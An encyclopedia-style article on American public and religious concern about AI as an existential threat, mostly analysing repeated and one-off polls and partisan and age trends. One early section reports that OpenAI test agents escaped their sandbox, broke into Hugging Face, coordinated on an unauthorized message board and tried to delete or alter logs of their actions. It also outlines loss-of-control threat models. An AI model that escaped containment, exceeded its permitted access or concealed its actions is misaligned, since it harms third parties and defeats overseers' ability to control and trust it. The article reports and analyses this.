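# Public and religious concern about AI as an existential threat, and how American politicians have responded

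## How the fear that AI could end humanity reached the public

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), an existential threat is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. Some AI researchers, company heads and politicians say AI may become such a danger. Others think the fear is exaggerated or draws attention away from harms AI already does. Pollsters have asked Americans about the threat since 2023. In September 2026, after a series of warnings from people in the industry, it also came up in sermons, papal statements and the campaign for the US midterm elections.

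### What the threat would consist of

Most versions of the fear concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, not the chatbots people use now. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies, the handful that build the most capable models at a given time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he listed the serious risks as losing control of AI systems, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. The first two might end humanity, in quite different ways, but economic disruption would not by itself.

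Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. It could arise because developers train a model on vast amounts of material, reward the answers they like and then test the result, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Sometimes the model pursues something its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In a weak model this is a nuisance, since someone can retrain it or switch it off. The worry is that a model good enough at planning, deception and hacking could prevent that. The danger would grow if AI improved quickly. AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wrote that this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems they are making.

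The concern about biological weapons is that people will use AI maliciously. Even a model that obeys its user perfectly could help a terrorist make a pathogen that only a few specialists could make today. Cyberattacks are a slightly odd item on the list, because it is hard to see how one could kill everybody. They matter because they could damage power, water and hospitals, and because an AI system outside human control might use hacking to get money and computers.

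Fears of job loss, faked videos and surveillance are different from the fear of extinction, and people who hold them may have no view about extinction. A country can recover from mass unemployment. A government that uses AI to watch all its citizens still consists of humans, so people remain in charge of the future, though perhaps the wrong people. These harms are also closer to most voters, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is worrying may well be thinking of their income. In June 2026, about 7 in 10 US adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to job losses over the next 20 years, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026).

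### From the 2023 letters to the Hugging Face attack

The fear is older than the companies that now voice it, but it first made widespread headlines in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a 22-word statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that the signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Critics immediately responded that AI was already doing harm by amplifying bias, exploiting labor and using up resources.

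Amodei now thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying their misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

An incident in July 2026 gave people warning about AI a concrete example. On July 16 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords or keys. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it offers the public. At that point it did not know whose AI it was.

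Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the AI was its own. Its staff had been testing how well several models could hack, including a research prototype that it never meant to release. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. An outside review by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, later found that the incident was far larger than anyone had supposed. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the review's findings that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Some tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

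How much this incident bears on extinction is a matter of judgment. OpenAI had left off the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full hacking ability. The goal was narrow, the damage was small, and Hugging Face's own staff and software caught the intrusion. But the agents coordinated to attack an outside company without any human telling them to, so OpenAI literally lost control of them, for a few days and on a small scale. Anthropic and Meta reported similar but less serious incidents within weeks.

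On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. News reports often shortened this to a call for a slowdown. The text, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future" and then describes the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

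### The warnings of September 2026

On the evening of September 8, California time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The people building AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade," though he gave no probability. He argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of competition, not that it was a sham, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

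The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). On September 9, he replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He rated the danger from existing models as low.

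People repeating the two statements soon conflated them. For example, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade", which would bring the deadline forward by about six years. The same blog counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts by September 13, 28 times the number for an earlier, much-discussed resignation from OpenAI. That count overstates the number of readers, since many people will have seen the posts several times, but probably few other statements about AI safety have spread so widely.

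Hubinger's figure is one expert's personal estimate, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. In November, Amodei objected to the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. The two views are compatible, since an estimate can include a guess about how people will behave, but readers could hardly have learned this from the September headlines.

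Amodei's first essay appeared on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, because recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up the whole industry and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a catastrophe would fall short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to grow if safeguards did not keep up.

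He proposed slowing AI development, not halting it. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and asked governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states as well. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump dismissed the warnings, while Pope Leo XIV and other religious leaders took them up.

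### Do the companies gain from the warnings?

Many people distrusted warnings that AI could kill people because they came from the companies selling it. This suspicion goes back at least to the 2023 statement, when a writer in Undark wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing". It resurfaced strongly in September. Serazio (2026) made the argument in a business magazine article, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. On the left, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, and that such talk distracts from damage AI is already doing. On the right, a commentator for The Daily Wire called the warnings "an op" but thought the concerns were serious whatever the motives behind them.

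In another version of this argument, public belief that AI is deadly could lead governments to write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Those rules would protect these companies from competitors, an outcome economists call regulatory capture.

Some circumstances supported the skeptics. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety. Investors did not seem frightened. Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) called the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Gavin Merrifield, who heads the British group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* that he was a little cynical about companies that became cautious just as their share prices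 looked shaky. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), pointing out that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. David Krueger, a researcher who was in the field before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns go back decades, even if executives "maybe sometimes" exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, as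 Fortune (2026) reported, so he stood to lose money by speaking.

The reply seems stronger on the question of sincerity. A belief that people held before they had anything to sell, or one that costs a man his shares, is hard to explain as marketing. But academics have an interest too, since a field that might end the world attracts grants and attention, and the writer in Undark had aimed the charge at AI scientists in general. A sincere warning can also be good for business. Seymour's complaint about distraction would hold even if every executive were sincere, and none of this settles whether the warnings are correct.

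### Reading a poll about AI

Most Americans have not read Amodei's essay or followed the quarrel over motives, and polls are the main way to learn what they think. A pollster interviews a sample of people who stand in for a much larger population, such as all US adults. The sample will differ somewhat from the population by chance, and the margin of error is the usual measure of that difference.

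Suppose a pollster picks 1,000 adults at random and 50% say that AI could end humanity. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 would give a result within 3 points of the true figure, so the true share is probably between 47% and 53%. Weighting the sample to match the population usually makes the margin somewhat larger, and the margin doesn't include errors caused by people who refuse to answer or misunderstand the question.

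A subgroup is a part of the sample, such as Republicans or churchgoers. If 250 of the 1,000 respondents are churchgoers, the margin of error for them alone is about 6 points, so a headline about churchgoers' views deserves more caution than one about the whole sample.

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question or its answer options are phrased. More people are likely to say yes to "Could AI end humanity?" than to "Will AI end humanity within ten years?" Wording also matters in the survey that Alexander cites, which combined extinction and permanent loss of power in one question. A researcher who expected humans to survive without power could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

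An issue's salience is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. A person may believe that AI could kill everyone and still vote based on grocery prices. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who lost a congressional primary in 2026 after AI companies spent millions against him, told Colvin that the salience of AI had "climbed dramatically". He may be right, but he also runs an advocacy group on the subject. Confirming his claim would require a poll in which people weigh AI against their other concerns.

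To measure change, a pollster has to run a repeated poll, which asks the same question in the same words at several dates. Chance affects both polls in a comparison, so with 1,000 people in each, a shift of less than about 4 points may not reflect a real change in opinion. The share of Americans who told Pew they expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, more than chance would easily produce even in samples of that size.

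## Repeated polls: who has become more worried since 2023

Americans overall were about as uneasy about AI in mid-2026 as in 2023, but Democrats and adults under 30 had become much more worried and Republicans somewhat less. Of the three pollsters that have repeated a question often enough to show such trends, only YouGov asks about human extinction. Pew Research Center and Gallup ask about milder feelings, so their results are a poor guide to how many people fear that AI will kill everyone.

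### YouGov's question on human extinction

YouGov interviews people online, using a large panel of volunteers. On April 3, 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ..." In that poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all.

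The poll may have primed people a little, because an earlier question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity." So YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens a few days later without the lead-in, and first let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46%, although AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

Concern then fell for a while. The figure was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% a year later (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), but it returned to 43% in a June 2025 YouGov poll.

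| Date of poll | People in sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The fall of 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024 is far larger than chance would produce. The recovery of 7 points by June 2025 is probably real too, but the evidence is less clear. Most of it came after March 2025, when the figure was still 37%. Fear therefore appears to have risen sharply by mid-2025 if measured from late 2024, but hardly at all if measured from April 2023.

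According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

YouGov led with this split rather than a total for all adults, but the two figures allow a rough estimate of the total. About 27% of American adults call themselves liberal and 31% conservative. If the level of concern among everyone else fell between the levels for those two groups, the total in September 2026 was between about 49% and 56%, higher than in any wave in the table. That assumption is fairly uncertain, since political moderates may be more or less worried about extinction than both groups.

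Some of the rise may be very recent, as the figures came out just after what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an "online panic" over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But the panic cannot explain the whole partisan split. Between February 18 and March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens a close variant of the question, about "a technology" rather than AI ending the human race. It found that 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. The variant doesn't belong in the table because some people may have had nuclear weapons in mind. Still, it suggests that a partisan gap had opened at least six months before the September warnings.

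### Is the rise among liberals larger than chance?

Whether chance could explain the 19-point rise depends on how many liberals the polls included. As a rough guide, 556 of the 2,060 adults in a May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026) called themselves liberal and 643 conservative. At the same shares, a poll of 1,000 would include about 270 liberals and 312 conservatives.

Suppose that both the 2023 poll and the September 2026 poll had only 1,000 people. That is the smallest sample in the table, so the assumption is cautious. The margin of error for the change is then:

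1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 270 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 270) = 0.083, or about 8 points.

The 8-point margin leaves out the effect of weighting. YouGov gave a margin of about 4 points for its June 2025 sample of 1,112, while the simple formula gives 2.9. Increasing the 8 points in the same proportion gives about 11. The 19-point rise is well above that, so liberals almost certainly became more concerned, by somewhere between 8 and 30 points.

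The same calculation for conservatives gives a margin of about 11 points around a fall of 1 point. Their concern probably changed little, but it could have risen or fallen by several points without the polls detecting it. The two groups moved apart by 20 points, with a wider margin of 15 to 16 points because four subgroups each add some error. The divergence exceeds its margin of error, but by less than the headline suggests.

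YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel and answer online, so they may spend more time than other people where talk of AI doom circulates. This could make all the percentages too high, but it affects the trend less as long as the panel stays much the same from year to year. Some people will also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal between 2023 and 2026, but it would take an implausible amount of switching to produce the 19-point change.

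### Unease about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 wave used slightly different wording. The latest, from June 22 to 28, 2026, had 3,488 respondents. Pew recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses, so nobody can volunteer.

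The table gives the percentage in each wave who felt more concerned than excited, with figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Wave | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
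| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all the growth in the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was new and the first open letters appeared. The share has barely changed since. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, and the two changes roughly cancel out. Pew emphasizes the rise among the young, and few people seem to have noticed the fall among the older group. The share of adults under 30 who are more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

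Opposite movements by party are hidden in the same total. Republicans used to be the more worried side, by about 15 points in 2021 according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Democrats' concern climbed from 31% that year to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, as Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, showed. They found that Republicans had meanwhile dropped from 59% in 2023 to 50%. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

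The June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, so the Democrats' 1-point lead was a statistical tie. By June 2026, Democrats were clearly more concerned than Republicans, as Colvin reported from Pew's figures. Democrats therefore overtook Republicans between the two surveys, before the resignations and essays of September 2026.

In a repeated poll, Gallup and Bentley University ask adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% chose more harm, up from 31% in 2025. The share was 40% in 2023, so the past year's rise only reversed most of an earlier fall. Just over half still thought that AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

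Adults under 30 are again the exception. In 2023, 30% of them thought AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 would be statistically significant if each survey included more than about 150 people under 30, or closer to 300 if weighting adds as much error as it does in YouGov's polls.

The figure for all adults hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while the figure for adults under 30 rose by 17 points, so older people must have become less negative. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, which implies a fall of roughly 5 points among everyone else. Pew's figures for people over 50 fit this estimate quite well.

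### Why unease is a poor proxy for fear of extinction

In 2023, older Americans were more concerned than younger ones about AI in daily life but less concerned that it would cause human extinction. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of people 65 and older. A few months later, Pew found that 42% of the youngest group and 61% of the oldest were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

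The pattern by party is similar. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were almost equally worried about extinction, while Pew's series found concern about AI 13 points higher among Republicans than Democrats. Ideology and party aren't quite the same, but they overlap enough to make the contrast informative.

Frequent users of AI also seem more worried about extinction, yet more of them expect AI to help society than to harm it. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never did. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly thought its effect on society would be positive, and 27% thought it would be negative. Perhaps frequent users are more impressed by what AI can do, and so find both the benefits and the catastrophe easier to believe in. However, the polls are two years apart, and the makeup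 of the group that uses AI frequently changed a great deal in that time.

Even the milder worries have not all increased. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

The timing also differs, since fear of extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024 while Pew's measure stayed within a point or two of 51%. A change in Pew's or Gallup's results may therefore not mean that fear of extinction has changed. This matters most for young adults, who have clearly become more negative about AI but were already the age group most afraid of extinction in 2023. Their growing unease may have nothing to do with extinction.

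### Polls after the September warnings

Pew asked about AI again in a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, 2026. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reported that more Americans now worried that AI was moving too fast. The shares who expected AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years also rose sharply, mostly because of young adults.

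The September warnings were largely about pace, which fits the concern about speed but not the concerns about the environment and schools. Dario Amodei included neither of those among the serious risks he listed when he called for a slowdown, and both are closer to the arguments people have about data centers and children using chatbots. So at least part of the rise in negative opinion in 2026 probably came from something other than talk of extinction.

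The sample is large enough to detect small changes, and Park's *Methodology* (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.5 points. It also reports a response rate of 88% for the survey itself, but only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting can correct for the age or education of the people who are missing, but not for differences in how they feel about technology that are unrelated to the traits Pew weights by.

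Two other pollsters asked about AI in September. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, eight in 10 wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A share that large must include many Republicans.

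The parties differed much more on how serious the risks were. In a poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). None of these questions mentions extinction, so they cannot extend the series that ended with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

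### Why the parties split

People may worry more about a powerful technology when the other party runs the government that is supposed to control it. Polls on trust fit this explanation well. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Anderson and Bishop found the reverse, with 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusting the US to regulate AI. The two questions were worded differently, but when Pew repeated its 2024 question in February 2026, Democrats were again more skeptical than Republicans.

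The party in power, however, explains trends in worry about AI less well than it explains distrust of a regulator. Democrats' concern in Pew's series rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. Conservatives' fear of extinction was practically the same in September 2026 as in 2023, although a friendly government should have reassured them after January 2025. Alarming news about AI may have canceled out any reassurance, and the existing polls cannot rule that out. A cleaner test would be whether the parties changed places again under a Democratic president.

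Voters also take cues from politicians they like. In September 2026 Trump called the warnings a "HOAX", while Democrats who might run for president competed to show that they took them seriously, as Colvin described. A Republican who had never thought about superintelligence could reasonably have concluded that it was a Democratic worry.

Democrats had overtaken Republicans in Pew's series by June 2026, so the September quarrel cannot have caused that change, though earlier, less prominent cues might have. The Washington Times (2026) linked the split to an administration that had promoted AI and cut back federal oversight since 2025.

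It is harder to say whether the September quarrel widened the gap. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, a gap of 13 points. The gap on "very serious" risks in late September was 24 points, but the questions differ, and Democrats might have been just as far ahead on "very serious" risks in May. To isolate the effect of cues, a pollster would have to show Trump's statement to a random half of the sample and compare the answers. The trend alone can't separate the effect of cues from the party-in-power explanation, because the president is both the head of the government and the Republicans' main source of cues.

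The third proposed cause is distrust of technology companies. The Washington Times cited the Axios Harris Poll, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, which found that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but sharply different ones two years later. The newspaper wrote that Democrats now had almost no favorable view of them. This is somewhat at odds with another result from the same poll, in which 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

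Gallup's figures support this explanation better for age than for party. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Their belief that AI does more harm than good jumped in the same year. Republicans remained the most trusting political group at 35%, which fits their lower concern, but their trust had fallen from 41%, the steepest drop of any party. If distrust were the main cause of worry, Republicans would be expected to have become noticeably more worried over that year. Even where distrust and worry rise together, the polls can't show which came first, because people who decide that AI is harmful have a reason to stop trusting the companies that use it.

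The partisan and age trends might also be partly the same trend, because young adults are more likely than older adults to be liberal. But if older liberals had not changed their minds, concern about extinction among young liberals would have had to rise by 38 points to produce the 19-point rise among all liberals, even if half of liberals were under 30, which is surely too many. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were already concerned, so nearly every young liberal would have to be concerned now. It is much more likely that older liberals became more concerned as well.

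## One-off polls on extinction: how the question shapes the answer

Published figures for the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity range from 4% to 73%, but public opinion has not swung that far. Three polls from the spring of 2023 alone found 61%, 46% and 4%, mainly because the pollsters asked about different things.

### Three polls from the spring of 2023

In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*. A month earlier, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 adults that April and estimated that 4% of the population thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction.

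A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI "could" threaten civilization. The collapse of civilization is also milder than extinction, since many people might survive it. So the 61% may include people who think this is very unlikely, and others who worry about something much less severe than extinction.

"Concerned" is harder to interpret. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the report for Rethink Priorities, pointed out that people might have been telling YouGov how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be bad, so someone who considers it very unlikely may still say "somewhat concerned", if only because "not at all concerned" sounds callous.

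Elsey and Moss tried to measure anxiety separately by asking how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, including job loss, so the share who regularly worried about extinction was presumably smaller.

Asking for the "most likely" cause of extinction shows only which threat people rank first. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance is very afraid of AI by most standards, but has to answer "nuclear war". The 4% figure therefore counts only the people who put AI first, and the other 96% could hold almost any view about how dangerous it is.

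One person could therefore give all three kinds of answer without contradicting herself. If she thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone this century and a 6% chance that nuclear war will, she may well say that AI could threaten civilization, that she is somewhat concerned, and that nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction. She would count toward the 61% and the 46% but not the 4%.

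Setting a deadline also changes the results considerably. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The same people answered both questions, so the deadline alone explains the difference. When YouGov asked without a deadline, 44% said extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. That higher figure may be partly due to the answer options, since "somewhat likely" is perhaps a little easier to agree with than "moderately likely".

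Vague answer options can understate serious fear as well as exaggerate mild fear. A person who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade might reasonably have chosen "slightly likely" and not been counted in the 9%.

Some people may also conceal a view that could make them look unhinged. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people attribute to others views they won't admit to holding. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who said they held this view themselves. The gap may mean that a few people were hiding their fear, or just that people are bad at guessing such percentages. Elsey and Moss said their data could not show which.

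The two polls also sampled people differently. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, an online survey site, and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole population would have said, while YouGov drew on its own panel of volunteers. These differences can move a result by several points, but they could hardly move it from 46% to 4%.

### AI compared with other feared causes

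In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of 11 and let them choose up to three as the most likely. The table compares these polls with the one by Rethink Priorities, which allowed a single choice from a shorter list. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the cause was not on the list.

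| Possible cause | Concerned about it (YouGov, April 2023) | Single most likely (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | Up to three most likely (YouGov, August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66 | 42 | 55 |
| World war | 66 | – | – |
| Pandemic | 53 | 8 | 26 |
| Climate change | 52 | 27 | 34 |
| AI | 46 | 4 | 16 |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42 | – | 12 |
| Asteroid | 37 | 9 | 22 |
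| Worldwide inability to have children | 31 | – | – |
| Alien invasion | 25 | – | 2 |

Many people say AI concerns them, but far fewer put it near the top of their list. AI came fifth of nine threats by concern in 2023, and last of the five specific causes in the Rethink Priorities poll. In August 2025 it came fifth of 11, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis at 15%. When people have to choose among threats, AI's share of responses falls by about two-thirds, while nuclear war keeps most of its share.

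The ranking of threats also depends on whether the pollster asks about concern or likelihood. AI ranked only seventh of nine by likelihood in YouGov's 2023 poll, ahead of infertility (36%) and alien invasion (25%). An act of God ranked third by likelihood, at 62%, but sixth by concern. Presumably many believers expect God to end the world someday and see no reason to be anxious about it.

People could choose only one answer in the 2023 poll but up to three in the August 2025 poll, so the rise from 4% to 16% choosing AI is not evidence that fear quadrupled. Excluding "don't know", the 2025 percentages add up to about 208, which means the average person chose only about two answers. Many who left out AI could have added it, so the three-answer limit alone doesn't explain AI's low score.

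Rankings can also reverse which party appears more worried about AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but six months later, when YouGov asked about technology ending humanity, Democrats were more worried. Climate change may explain this, since 56% of Democrats chose it and only 12% of Republicans did. A Democrat who feared AI could easily have filled the list with climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic. The 6-point gap could be due to chance, since the groups included only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI.

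Adults under 30 were far more concerned about AI in 2023 than people 65 and older, but YouGov found almost the same gap in concern about human extinction in general, at 62% to 29%. The gap was also about as wide for asteroids and alien invasions, although there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. So young adults' greater fear of AI was at least partly a greater tendency to worry about the end of the world.

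### Polls from October 2025 to September 2026

In a poll with Yahoo from October 23 to 27, 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future." For the prediction "AI will destroy humanity," 20% said very likely and 34% said somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding.

The question had no option for people who were unsure, so the other 47% all called it unlikely. On the previous question, about AI's effect on humanity, 13% had chosen "not sure". If 13% of each side had done so here, the share calling it likely would have fallen from 53% to 46% (0.53 × 0.87), which is less than a majority.

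A majority of respondents thought each of the five predictions likely, even though some are hard to reconcile. For instance, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Since those shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents called both likely. Some were probably agreeing with whatever prediction they had just read, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Respondents found the destruction of humanity the least likely of the five.

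In another poll about seven months later, only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Between those two polls, in February and March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and found 41% concerned, including only 14% who were very concerned. Working in the industry seemed to make little difference, since 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned.

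Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. The poll began the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, at the height of the September warnings. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

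The headline figure depends on which answers are counted. It is 17% if only people who are almost certain are included, 37% if those who see a significant risk are added, and 63% if those who see a moderate risk are added too. News reports used the 63% figure and called it about two-thirds. But a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified, so Landymore's headline fits the 17% or perhaps the 37% better than the 63%. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous if people were judging whether AI *could* destroy humanity, because someone can be almost certain that it could without expecting that it will.

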